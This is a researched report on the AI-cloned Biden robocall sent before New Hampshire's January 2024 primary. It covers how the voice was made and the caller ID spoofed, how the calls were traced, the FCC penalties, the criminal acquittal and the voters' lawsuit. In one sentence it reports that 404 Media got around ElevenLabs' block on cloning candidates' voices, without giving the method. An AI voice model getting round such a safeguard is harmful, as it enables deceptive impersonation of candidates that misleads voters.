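# The fake Biden robocall before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary

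## How the calls were made and traced, January and February 2024

On Sunday, 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a telemarketing company placed 9,581 automated phone calls to likely Democratic voters in the state. People who answered heard an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice asking them to "save" their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and a magician in New Orleans used commercial AI software to turn it into speech. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone and broadcast services, later fined Kramer $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

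A robocall is an automated call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Robocalls meant to keep people from voting were not new. *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024) cites a 2020 scheme that also ended in an FCC fine. Kramer added voice cloning, which uses AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular person. He combined it with spoofing, an older trick that displays a number other than the real caller's.

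Different federal laws govern the fake voice and the spoofed caller ID. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) forbids calls in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to mobile phones, and many such calls to home lines, unless the person called has consented. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids spoofing caller ID to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

### A primary without the president on the ballot

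New Hampshire law requires the state to hold the first presidential primary in the country. In February 2023 the Democratic National Committee (DNC) adopted a calendar that put South Carolina first instead, on 3 February 2024, with New Hampshire and Nevada three days later. New Hampshire's secretary of state nevertheless set the primary for 23 January, and the DNC stripped the state of its 34 convention delegates. On 6 January a DNC committee called the contest "meaningless". John Formella, the state's Republican attorney general, responded with a letter accusing the DNC of voter suppression. By the end of January he was also investigating the robocall as possible voter suppression.

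Biden kept his name off the ballot to comply with the DNC. Some New Hampshire Democrats thought a loss by default would hurt him, so they organized a campaign to have voters write his name in. Biden won with 79,100 votes (63.8%) to 24,377 (19.7%) for Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging him for the nomination. The DNC let the state's delegates attend the convention after all, after the state party held a small contest of its own in April.

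### The script and the recording

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the most detailed account of the scheme, based on emails, text messages, subpoena responses and an interview that Kramer gave investigators on 29 February. Kramer had spent decades in politics, mostly on Democratic campaigns, and claimed to have worked in 38 states.

On Friday, 19 January, before he had a recording, Steve Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of people by phone, to make about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who dabbled in AI. Carpenter sent back two versions of the audio at 10:13.

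Carpenter had used ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells speech-generating software. 404 Media reported that for an introductory price of $1 a month, a customer could upload about a minute of anyone's speech and have the cloned voice read any typed text. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) reports that Carpenter said the fake audio cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 through Venmo, a payment app.

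The Biden audio was Carpenter's third voice job for Kramer. The first two imitated Senator Lindsey Graham, apparently for automated polls of Republican primary voters. Carpenter told NBC News he believed the campaigns had approved the imitations and did not know how Kramer would use the Biden audio. Kramer later said the same about Carpenter in a radio interview.

Kramer's script had Biden complain that Republicans were trying to get nonpartisan and Democratic voters to vote in the Republican primary ("What a bunch of malarkey"). It said that voting on Tuesday would only help elect Donald Trump and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". Kramer told investigators that he included "malarkey" because people know it as Biden's catchphrase and it gets their attention. Much of the script is ordinary partisan argument, but the word "save" is deceptive because people who vote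 in a primary can still vote in November. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office (2024) corrected this the next day and told voters to disregard the message entirely.

### From Kramer to the voters' phones

On Saturday Kramer also emailed Voice Broadcasting the list of people to call. According to the file's title, they were New Hampshire Democrats who had voted in the February 2020 presidential primary. Kramer later said he wanted people likely to vote for a Democrat. He asked for the calls to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday and finish by 8:45, and for the message to play both to people who picked up and to answering machines.

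Kramer's last step was to choose the number that caller ID would display. He wanted a New Hampshire area code, because people there are more likely to answer a local call, and a number belonging to someone connected with the Biden write-in effort. He looked up the filings of Granite for America, the political action committee behind much of that effort, and took its treasurer's number. The FCC did not name the treasurer, but PolitiFact reporter Amy Sherman identified her as Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Kramer told investigators that he chose her number deliberately and expected her media contacts to matter. Sullivan was asking Democrats to turn out and write in Biden's name, but the calls showing her number used an imitation of Biden's voice to ask them to stay home.

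With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a sentence at the end, not in the Biden voice, telling people to call Sullivan's number to stop getting calls. Sullivan knew nothing about the robocalls. At about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the scheduled start, a man called her to ask about a political call he had just received that appeared to come from her. By 8 p.m. she had received ten more calls from numbers she did not recognize. She returned one, and a woman said that President Biden had called and that the caller ID had shown the name of Sullivan's spouse, who held the phone account. The woman asked to be taken off the list. Sullivan left her dinner to try to correct the message, and on Monday morning she reported the calls to the attorney general's office.

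Voice Broadcasting sent the calls using the equipment and services of Life Corporation, a Texas company under the same ownership and control. Life passed the calls to Lingo Telecom and other originating providers, the phone companies that put calls onto the public network. State officials called Lingo a Texas company, but the FCC lists its headquarters in Michigan. Lingo also digitally vouched for the false caller ID, and the FCC later penalized it for doing so.

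### How many calls

Published totals for the robocall range from 5,000 to 25,000, mostly because people were counting different things. Kramer asked for about 25,000 calls, but in his interview he recalled sending the message to 5,000 people. Nomorobo, a call-blocking service, estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 during the investigation, and news reports used that range or a figure within it. A CNN story carried by the Colorado station KRDO gave the total as "more than 20,000 people".

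The documented figure is 9,581 calls started, which Life gave the FCC in response to a subpoena, along with the time of the last call, 7:12 p.m. The number of voters who heard the message could be much lower, because some people may not have picked up or listened to the end.

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) against Lingo attributes 3,978 of the 9,581 calls to the company, which leaves 5,603 for other providers. Shortly before the notice came out, Lingo told the FCC that it had actually signed 13,235 calls from Life showing Sullivan's number, more than Life's total for the whole evening. The FCC did not have time to check the new figure and left it out of its calculations. It still used 9,581 when it fined Kramer four months later.

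The calls cannot have changed the winner, because Biden beat Phillips by 54,723 votes, more than five times Life's count of the calls and about four times Lingo's higher count. They may have kept some people at home, but no published study appears to have measured whether they reduced turnout.

### Tracing the voice

Investigators could use the sound of the recording to identify the software that made it, and then whoever had used that software. They could also trace whoever had ordered the calls through the phone companies' records.

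At first it was unclear whether the voice was AI or a human impressionist. Within four days, Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, concluded that it was AI-generated. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) describes the analysis ("TTS" is text-to-speech, software that reads typed text aloud). Pindrop took a 39-second clip, filtered out silence, noise and music, and reduced the audio to phone quality. It then cut the clip into 155 quarter-second segments and gave each a "liveness" score from 0 for synthetic to 1 for authentic. After the first two seconds, the score dropped below 0.3, Pindrop's threshold for a live voice, and stayed there to the end.

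To identify the software, Pindrop reduced the recording's acoustic features to a mathematical fingerprint and compared it with those of 122 text-to-speech systems. It found a 99% likelihood that the audio came from "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components". Traces of synthesis were strong in words with "f" and "s" sounds, such as "preference" and "difference", and in sentences that Biden had probably never spoken, like the one about pressing two to opt out. They were much weaker in "What a bunch of malarkey", which he says often.

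The 99% figure deserves some caution because it came from running Pindrop's proprietary model on a single clip, Balasubramaniyan gave no error rate, and Pindrop had a product to sell. As a check, the company ran the audio through ElevenLabs' public detector, which gave an 84% probability that the clip was made with ElevenLabs' technology.

Reporters Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*, got a very different answer when they tried the same detector on both the copy the attorney general's office had given them and Pindrop's cleaned-up version. In March, Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, ran the attorney general's copy through four free tools. Biometric Update, a trade publication, relayed an early result from Clarity, another detection company.

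| Detector | Copy of the recording | Result | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs' own | Attorney general's, January | 2% likely to be synthetic or ElevenLabs' | Murphy and colleagues |
| ElevenLabs' own | Pindrop's cleaned version | 84% match | Murphy and colleagues |
| ElevenLabs' own | Attorney general's, March | 2%, "very unlikely" | Tuquero |
| AI or Not | Attorney general's, March | "likely human" | Tuquero |
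| PlayHT | Attorney general's, March | error message | Tuquero |
| DeepFake-O-Meter | Attorney general's, March | 69.7% likely to be AI | Tuquero |
| Clarity | not stated | 80% likely to be a deepfake | Biometric Update |

Tuquero could not tell why ElevenLabs' detector scored the call at 2% when Pindrop had got 84% from it. The pair of tests by Murphy and colleagues suggest that the cleaning made the difference. A phone line compresses sound and strips out data that a detector relies on, and a moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum said that the tool could recognize the company's audio only from the raw file, which investigators of a robocall rarely have. Still, Siwei Lyu, a specialist in audio forensics at the University at Buffalo, used ElevenLabs' detector to conclude that the company's software had probably made the call, so the tool was useful on at least some copies. But V.S. Subrahmanian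 of Northwestern University, whose group had tested 14 publicly available audio detectors, told Tuquero that he could not recommend any of them.

Pindrop was right, and the better evidence for that came from ElevenLabs' own records. A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that within days of Pindrop's finding, ElevenLabs had traced the audio to a user and suspended the account. Carpenter later showed NBC News the notice that the company had closed his account for "unusual activity", which he said happened days after the story broke. Cloning a voice required a credit card, so ElevenLabs probably had a good lead on the customer's identity about a month before the public did. It is unclear whether the company passed that on to New Hampshire. On 6 February the attorney general's office still said it could not confirm press reports about ElevenLabs.

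The company publicly declined to discuss the case and said it took misuse extremely seriously. At the time of the call, its rules allowed clones of politicians if listeners could clearly tell they were hearing parody. It then explicitly banned cloning the voices of politicians running for office and added a technical block to enforce the ban. 404 Media found a way around the block and got a Biden clone that could be made to say anything. In January, Balasubramaniyan had suggested a different safeguard, checking that a real person had consented to each clone, which would not depend on a list of protected names.

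### Tracing the calls

Spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen, but each phone company that carries the call still has a record of where the call came from. In a traceback, investigators start with a known call and ask each company in turn for that record, until they reach the customer who placed the call. In the United States, an industry consortium called the Industry Traceback Group does this work under a federal law against robocalls.

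*Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), from the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, describes the first part of the search. Nomorobo and YouMail, another call-blocking service, helped identify specific calls, and the state then asked the consortium to trace them. The trace led to Lingo, which named Life as its customer. On 6 February, sixteen days after the calls, Formella announced that the source was Life and its founder, Walter Monk.

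Federal and state authorities sent warnings the same day. The FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating unlawful robocalls and told all other US providers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic without legal risk if it failed to act within 48 hours. This was a serious threat, because Lingo's customers could not reach people on other networks if those networks refused its calls. Formella's office ordered Life to stop breaking the state's law against voter suppression and sent subpoenas to both companies. A task force of state attorneys general wrote to Life separately about federal telephone law. Lingo had already cut Life off by then. Its spokesperson said it had suspended the account on the day the task force first made contact, according to Axios' *Fake Biden robocall traced to companies in Texas, New Hampshire AG says* (2024).

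Calling Life "the source" was premature, and the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office added that it was still investigating whether Life had acted for someone else. Life had, and its response to an FCC subpoena, dated 7 February, said that Voice Broadcasting had used its equipment and that Voice Broadcasting's client was Steve Kramer. If that date applies to the whole response, federal investigators had Kramer's name more than two weeks before any journalist published it.

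### Carpenter and Kramer come forward

That name came from Carpenter, whose account NBC News published on 23 February, backed by text messages, call logs and payment records. He demonstrated the method for the reporters, using one of their voices instead of Biden's. He said he regretted his part and wanted people to know how easy it had been.

Three days later Kramer admitted he was behind the calls. He told Ramer (2024), of the Associated Press, that he had paid Carpenter the $150 and had meant the call as a warning about AI, not as an attempt to sway the primary.

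Kramer's work for Phillips made that harder to accept. Phillips was Biden's main opponent on the New Hampshire ballot, and his campaign had paid Kramer $259,946 in December and January to get Phillips onto the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, mostly by collecting signatures. The campaign said the work had also included a robocall featuring Phillips' own voice.

The Phillips campaign denied any part in the fake call. Its press secretary said that if Kramer had made it, he had done so "of his own volition", and Phillips called the behavior despicable. NBC News saw no evidence that the campaign had directed Kramer. He told a New York radio host on 28 February that the campaign "had no idea I was doing this", and told investigators the next day that he had not discussed the plan to use Sullivan's number with anyone else.

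## The FCC's penalties for the phone company and for Kramer

Kramer chose the false number, which belonged to Kathleen Sullivan. Lingo Telecom, a phone company, digitally signed thousands of the calls, stating that it had verified the caller's link to that number when it had not. On 23 May 2024 the FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million and Kramer $6 million. In its press release the FCC (2024) described the Lingo case as the first of its kind. It also said that such a proposal, called a notice of apparent liability, contains only allegations. The target can respond to them, and the final fine cannot exceed the proposed one.

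### How a phone company signs a call

STIR/SHAKEN, which FCC rules required on internet-based phone networks from 30 June 2021, relies mainly on originating providers such as Lingo. The provider attaches data to each call with the caller ID number and a grade for how much the provider knows about the caller. It signs the data using public-key cryptography, and the data travels with the call through every company that carries it.

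The recipient's phone company checks the signature. A digital certificate shows that the signer is who it claims to be and has permission to sign. The recipient's company can then use the grade, which the industry calls an attestation, along with other information to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

| Attestation | What the signing company asserts |
| --- | --- |
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number shown |
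| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with whoever started the call, as with many calls from abroad |

The cryptography shows who signed a call but not whether the signer checked anything, so a call showing a false number can still have a valid signature.

### Why Lingo gave the calls an A

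All 3,978 calls that the FCC attributed to Lingo carried an A-level attestation. In February 2024, Lingo told the FCC that one of its switches had "inadvertently" signed the calls that way. In March, answering a subpoena, it said it had verified the number through its contract with its customer, Life Corporation. The FCC could not tell which explanation was accurate and found an apparent violation either way.

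According to the March explanation, Lingo gave an A to calls showing numbers that it had assigned to a customer. Life had also bought a type of connection that let it display numbers assigned by other phone companies. Lingo gave those calls an A too, provided the customer certified that it would identify its own customers and had a verified link to the numbers they used. Life had certified this on a one-page, check-the-box form that Lingo had drafted, dated 2 July 2021. Lingo was still relying on that form two and a half years later when it vouched for calls showing Sullivan's cell phone number.

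Lingo settled in August 2024. The FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024) lists three reasons the company had for trusting Life: the certification, Lingo's own earlier research on Life as a customer, and 16 years of Life's traffic. These were fair reasons to think Life was a real business with a steady record, but none of them connected Life, or anyone Life was calling for, to Sullivan's number. Lingo took no further step to find out whether Life's customers could use the number.

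The FCC's main objection was that an A means the signing company has established the link between the customer and the number, while a blanket form "shifts the entire responsibility" to the customer. The technical standard gives Lingo some support, because it lists a business agreement as one example of how a company can establish that a customer may use a number, including a number from another provider. But a form that covers every number a customer might display is weak evidence about any one of them. Under the standard's definitions, these calls should probably have carried a B.

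The FCC argued that the A made other companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. That is plausible, but the FCC did not estimate how many calls would have been stopped, so it is hard to say how much difference a B would have made. The FCC wrote in its notice that reasonable customer checks "could have potentially limited" the damage, and elsewhere that they would likely have exposed the hoax and prevented the consequences. The weaker claim is safer because, on the FCC's own figures, more than half of the calls reached the network through other providers, so better checks at Lingo alone would not necessarily have stopped them.

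### The $2 million proposal and the settlement

The FCC had never set a standard fine for a wrong attestation, so it applied the $1,000 per call that it used in spoofing cases, reasoning that STIR/SHAKEN exists to combat spoofing. Staff had verified 2,000 of Lingo's calls, which brought the total to $2 million. The FCC left the amount per call at $1,000, although the law allowed up to $24,496 per violation.

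Two of the five commissioners, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, concurred but wrote separately to express doubts. Carr warned against "rulemaking through enforcement", meaning that the FCC might be inventing a duty and punishing a company for breaching it in the same document. Simington thought Lingo's defense was not unreasonable, because the FCC had never required more, and he thought the company had probably complied with industry standards. He asked whether other phone companies now had to rewrite all their customer contracts, and whether they would owe $1,000 a call if they didn't. He accepted that the FCC sometimes has to act this way in an emergency, but wanted it to start writing clear rules immediately.

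Simington had a point about the lack of clear instructions. The FCC cited a general duty to know one's customers and take effective measures against illegal calls, which does not specify what a company must check before giving an A. It also cited a policy from STIR/SHAKEN's governing body that treats any A on an illegally spoofed call as improper. Read literally, that policy would fault a company whenever a customer fooled it, however careful the company had been. But Lingo had not checked the number at all, so its case is a poor test of that problem.

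The commissioners never had to resolve the disagreement, because on 21 August the head of the FCC's Enforcement Bureau ended the case by approving a consent decree, a settlement with the force of an FCC order. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, with $100,000 due in the first month and three installments of $300,000 over the rest of the year.

The decree also bars Lingo from signing a call with an A unless Lingo itself provided the number to the caller. This is stricter than the industry standard, and it would have ruled out an A for Sullivan's number, which belonged to a US Cellular account. Before selling the type of connection that Life used, Lingo must collect records confirming a business customer's legal name and address, proof that the business is in good standing, and confirmation that no court or agency has found it in violation of robocall law. Lingo must also vet other phone companies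 before carrying their calls, and it may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for calls. It must appoint a compliance officer and report to the FCC until August 2027, or longer if it breaks the terms. The decree binds only Lingo, so it did not create the general rules that Simington had asked for.

Lingo agreed that two paragraphs of facts were accurate, but only for the purposes of the decree and FCC civil enforcement. They cover its attestation policy, its reasons for trusting Life, and its failure to check further. Lingo did not admit that any of this broke the rules.

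### Why Kramer's fine rests on the phone number

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which covers the number a call displays. The FCC noted that a violation does not depend on the call's content. Kramer would have committed the same violation if he had hired a human impressionist and still displayed Sullivan's number. If he had displayed his own number, the Act would not have applied even with the cloned voice, and the FCC would have needed the TCPA, the law on artificial voices. The FCC did not confirm that the TCPA covers AI voices until 8 February, after the calls.

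The FCC had to find that Kramer knowingly caused the calls to show misleading or inaccurate caller ID and did so with an intent the Act forbids. It did not have to show that he had broken the law repeatedly or willfully, or warn him first.

It was easy to show that Kramer acted knowingly, because he had admitted choosing Sullivan's number on purpose and had given Voice Broadcasting written instructions. The number was inaccurate because Sullivan had not made the calls. It was misleading because it had a New Hampshire area code and belonged to a prominent local Democrat, which disguised the source of the calls.

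For intent to defraud, the FCC started from the traditional definition of fraud in common law, which has five elements:

1. a false statement
2. about something material
3. made by someone who knows it is false
4. with the intent to deceive
5. on which another person then acts.

The FCC found three false statements in the calls: that Biden had recorded the message, that voting in the primary would use up a vote needed in November, and that people could call Sullivan's number to get off the list. The script only implies the November claim, with the word "save", but a consultant with Kramer's experience knew it was false. Kramer also asked for a clone of Biden's voice and wrote Biden's catchphrase into the script, which was good evidence that he wanted people to believe they were hearing the president.

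Kramer's behavior afterward suggests that he wanted to stay hidden. The morning after the calls, he texted Carpenter a link to a news story about them with the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter said in a court declaration that Kramer had told him the call could not be traced because it was spoofed. He also told NBC News that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails.

The FCC left out the fifth element. The Act prohibits spoofing done *with the intent* to defraud, even if the attempt fails, so the FCC did not need to find a voter who had believed the message or stayed home because of it. That mattered because proving why someone did not vote would have been very difficult.

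The FCC also found that Kramer intended to harm both the voters and Sullivan. It had held in earlier cases that unwanted callbacks harm the person whose number a spoofer uses, and Kramer knew that automated calls draw responses. He told investigators he had used Sullivan's number because he knew she "would blow it up", apparently meaning she would make the calls public.

That remark fits Kramer's claim that he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. In a radio interview, he compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to show its flaws. Even if this was his real motive, it is a weak defense against the FCC's case. The demonstration depended on voters believing the call was real, so he could have intended both to deceive them and to warn the public. The FCC treated his public justifications as a lack of remorse and counted them against him.

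### How the FCC got to $6 million

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or $2,000 for each call in a sample of 3,000 on which its staff had verified the spoofed number. It started with its usual $1,000 per spoofed call and doubled that because it judged that Kramer had acted intentionally, caused substantial harm and committed egregious misconduct by interfering with an election.

| | Lingo (proposed) | Kramer (imposed) |
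| --- | --- | --- |
| Violation | A-level attestation on a spoofed call | Spoofing with intent to defraud and cause harm |
| Base amount per call | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Adjustment | none | doubled |
| Calls charged | 2,000 of 3,978 | 3,000 of 9,581 |
| Total | $2 million | $6 million |
| Legal maximum per violation | $24,496 | $14,067 |

A fine for all 9,581 calls at the same rate would have been about $19.2 million. In spoofing cases, the FCC usually bases its fine on only a sample of the calls, because checking every call can take a long time and the agency considers the smaller fine enough to punish and deter.

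Kramer confirmed by email on 24 May that he had received the proposed fine, but he did not otherwise respond. The FCC received no arguments against the fine and adopted it in full on 26 September.

### Simington's dissent

Simington dissented, but the published order contains no explanation from him. He was probably following a position he had stated a few weeks earlier in a case about children's television, *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation, et al*, in which the FCC fined 19 groups of TV stations a total of $3,334,000 for breaking limits on advertising. Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024) quotes his dissent in that case. He wrote that he was "obligated to dissent from any decision purporting to impose a monetary forfeiture" until the FCC formally determined the limits of its power. He wanted the agency to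 open an inquiry into the question, according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024).

Radio World's *Simington Dissents Are Due to Concern Over FCC's Forfeitures* reports that an FCC spokesperson pointed to the same statement when asked about two other dissents that Simington had not explained. So his vote in Kramer's case was probably an objection to FCC fines in general rather than a defense of Kramer.

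### Does Kramer have to pay?

Simington's worry came from *SEC v. Jarkesy*, which the Supreme Court had decided in June 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had been imposing penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The Court held that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the most important factor was that civil penalties exist to punish. The Court also noted that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud. Kramer's case seemed open to challenge on both grounds, since the FCC had punished him without a jury and had applied the common-law elements of fraud.

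AT&T and Verizon challenged the FCC's power to impose fines in a separate dispute. In 2024 the agency had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued in court that they should have had a jury trial. One federal appeals court agreed and threw out AT&T's fine. Another upheld Verizon's, reasoning that the FCC's order did not by itself force anyone to pay.

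On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the FCC in *Federal Communications Commission, et al. v. AT&T, Inc*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the fines are constitutional because they create no obligation to pay. The FCC cannot seize property to collect a fine. An unpaid fine accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot hold its existence against the company or person in other proceedings. To get the money, the Justice Department has to sue within five years, and the defendant can then have a jury trial that decides the facts anew, giving no weight to the FCC's findings.

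Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about the right to a jury but dissented because the Court gave the companies no relief. He argued that they had paid because the FCC ordered that payment "shall be made" within thirty days. Kramer's order uses the same words. It also follows the same procedure as the AT&T and Verizon orders, so the ruling should apply to it directly.

When the FCC adopted the $6 million fine, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, told people who flood phones with calls like Kramer's, "we will find you and you will pay." Under the 2026 ruling, however, Kramer does not have to pay unless he loses in court. It is unclear whether he has paid anything. The Justice Department has until about the end of September 2029 to sue to collect the fine, but no such suit appears to have been reported.

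The Justice Department has sued over unpaid robocall fines before. *DOJ Sues To Collect FCC's $9.9M Fine From Racist Robocaller* (Kochman, 2021) describes a case against a Montana man who had made thousands of racist and antisemitic calls. But the department does not have to sue, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it could decline because it lacks resources or has other priorities. The Service also expects that more people may now refuse to pay and wait to see what happens.

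If the government sued Kramer, it would have strong evidence, including his emails and his recorded interview. It would still have to persuade a jury that he intended to defraud or harm someone. A New Hampshire jury has already acquitted him of state criminal charges over the same calls, though a civil case would have a lower standard of proof.

Lingo's $1 million penalty is smaller than Kramer's but easier to enforce. By signing the decree, the company accepted the sum as a debt to the government, gave up its right to challenge the settlement, and agreed to pay interest if it missed an installment.

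## The criminal trial and the voters' lawsuit, 2024 to 2025

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for trying to deter people from voting, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Five months later, a federal judge held him liable for the same calls in a lawsuit brought by three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group that registers voters and encourages them to vote. The jury had heard Kramer's defense and could convict only if the state proved its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The federal judge applied different laws, and Kramer never responded to the lawsuit.

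### The criminal charges

Kramer first appeared in Belknap County Superior Court, in Laconia, on 5 June 2024. The Free Speech Project's *Political consultant behind AI-generated fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire posts bail* (2024) notes that his bail covered only the first six of 26 charges. The rest were in other courts. By the time of the trial, he faced 22 charges, 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate.

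No published account appears to explain what happened to the other four charges. The docket in Belknap Superior Court's *State v. Steven Kramer* (2024) lists four related cases as consolidated with the Belknap case and two more only as cross-references, so the missing charges may have been in those two.

Ramer gives the wording of both offenses in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*. Each felony count accused Kramer of trying to stop or discourage a voter by using "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading or spurious grounds or information". Because this covers attempts, prosecutors did not have to find a voter who had stayed home. Each misdemeanor count alleged that he had falsely represented himself as a candidate, through his own conduct or another person's. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanor up to one, for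 a theoretical maximum of 88 years across all counts.

### What the judge let jurors hear

Prosecutors asked Judge Elizabeth Leonard to stop Kramer from arguing that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, saying this was irrelevant and could confuse jurors. She refused in March 2025, ruling that the DNC's actions in its dispute with New Hampshire, and how Kramer understood them, could help show why he sent the calls and what he meant them to do.

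Leonard did grant a request to accept as fact that the state had held its presidential primary, as defined by law, on 23 January 2024. Jurors would learn of her conclusion but would not have to accept it, so the defense could still dispute whether there had been a real election.

### The defense's case

Thomas Reid, Kramer's lawyer, told jurors that the DNC, not Kramer, had attacked their primary. He called the robocall "opinion and commentary" on the DNC's decision to block the state's delegates. He said of Kramer, "He didn't see it as a real election, because it wasn't." Brendan O'Donnell, the prosecutor, called the robocall a brazen attack on the integrity of the primary.

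The defense also called David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state. Litterst's *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused* reports his testimony that the primary is designed to elect convention delegates and that the national party decides whether to accept them. This gave Kramer some support, since the DNC was still refusing the delegates when the calls went out. But Scanlan was describing a dispute over what the party would do with the result, not saying that the state had held no election.

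The script is also hard to reconcile with Reid's account of it. The script never mentioned the DNC or the delegates. It called Tuesday's vote "the New Hampshire Presidential Preference Primary" and urged people not to vote because voting would help Republicans.

Kramer had earlier defended the message differently. CyberScoop's *Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won't 'get anywhere'* quotes him asking how the League could sue him when he had told Democrats not to vote in a Republican primary they couldn't vote in anyway. The script included a complaint about Republicans recruiting voters for their primary, but its advice about voting on Tuesday was not limited to that primary.

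Reid also argued that the message had not told anyone not to vote. It contained no direct order to stay home, but the charge was attempting to deter people from voting, and the message told Democrats that their vote mattered "in November, not this Tuesday". The first half dozen prosecution witnesses contradicted Reid. Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received the call, asked, "How else would one take it?" He said he was horrified that anybody would try to influence the vote. No recipient quoted in the trial coverage said the call had kept them from voting.

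On the impersonation charges, Reid argued that the message never named Biden and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. The first argument seems weak, because the voice and the phrase "What a bunch of malarkey" were meant to make listeners think of Biden. The second was stronger, since a juror could reasonably doubt that Biden was a candidate in New Hampshire when he had deliberately stayed off the ballot there, even though he was seeking re-election.

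### Was it a warning about AI?

Kramer testified that he had meant the robocall as a warning about AI in campaigns. According to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*, he said that he was getting frequent calls from people using AI in campaigns, that the lack of rules worried him, and that he made it his New Year's resolution to act. "This is going to be my one good deed this year," he recalled thinking. He said he had no regrets and was "positive" he had done nothing illegal.

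O'Donnell argued that Kramer had behaved like someone who "knew it was wrong and was trying to get away with it". Kramer had paid Carpenter through his father's online account and invented a client's name when emailing a company involved in sending the calls. He did not contact the authorities until Carpenter had named him publicly and investigators had begun tracing the calls to him.

Kathleen Sullivan, whose number the calls displayed, testified that Kramer phoned her months afterward. He told her he had used her number because he knew she would contact law enforcement and the media, and that he had wanted to highlight the dangers of AI. She did not believe him and told the jury that he had "tried to suppress the vote."

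Choosing Sullivan fits a stunt that Kramer expected to become news. But the stunt could work as a warning only if someone told the public its purpose, and Kramer said nothing publicly for five weeks, until after Carpenter had exposed him. The evidence best fits Kramer wanting the call to attract attention without being identified as its source. He could still have been sincerely worried about AI.

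### The verdict

On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. The jurors gave no reasons. Ramer wrote in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that they "apparently agreed" with the defense that the suppression law did not cover a straw poll and that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate.

That is a reasonable guess, since each argument would defeat one set of charges. Jurors may instead have accepted that the primary was real and doubted that Kramer meant to deter anyone from voting in it. Some may have been angrier at the DNC than at him. Leonard's rulings allowed the defense to raise all of this. The verdict means the state did not prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, but it does not show which part failed.

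### The voters' lawsuit

The civil case, *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, had begun more than a year before the verdict. The national League, its New Hampshire branch and three voters filed it in federal court on 14 March 2024, against Kramer, Lingo Telecom and Life Corporation. The plaintiffs, who made four claims, later added Voice Broadcasting, the company Kramer had hired to place the calls.

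| Law | What it forbids | Basic damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Intimidating, threatening or coercing people for voting or trying to vote, or attempting to do so | none awarded |
| TCPA | Calling a home line with an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent, unless an exemption applies | $500 |
| New Hampshire RSA 664:14-a | Sending a prerecorded political message without saying whom it is for and who paid | $1,000 |
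| New Hampshire RSA 664:14-b | Knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from | $1,000 |

Kramer's criminal defenses would not have helped him much against most of these claims. The TCPA applies whether or not there is an election. The state law on misrepresenting a call's origin covers calls with information about any candidate or party, and the script discussed both major parties.

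### Can a lie count as intimidation?

The voting rights claim was less certain. The robocall misled people about their votes, but it did not threaten to do anything to them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024) argued for a broad reading of section 11(b). Under that reading, conduct violates the section if it was, or could have been, objectively intimidating, threatening or coercive, and plaintiffs need not prove that the caller intended to intimidate anyone or that any voter stayed home.

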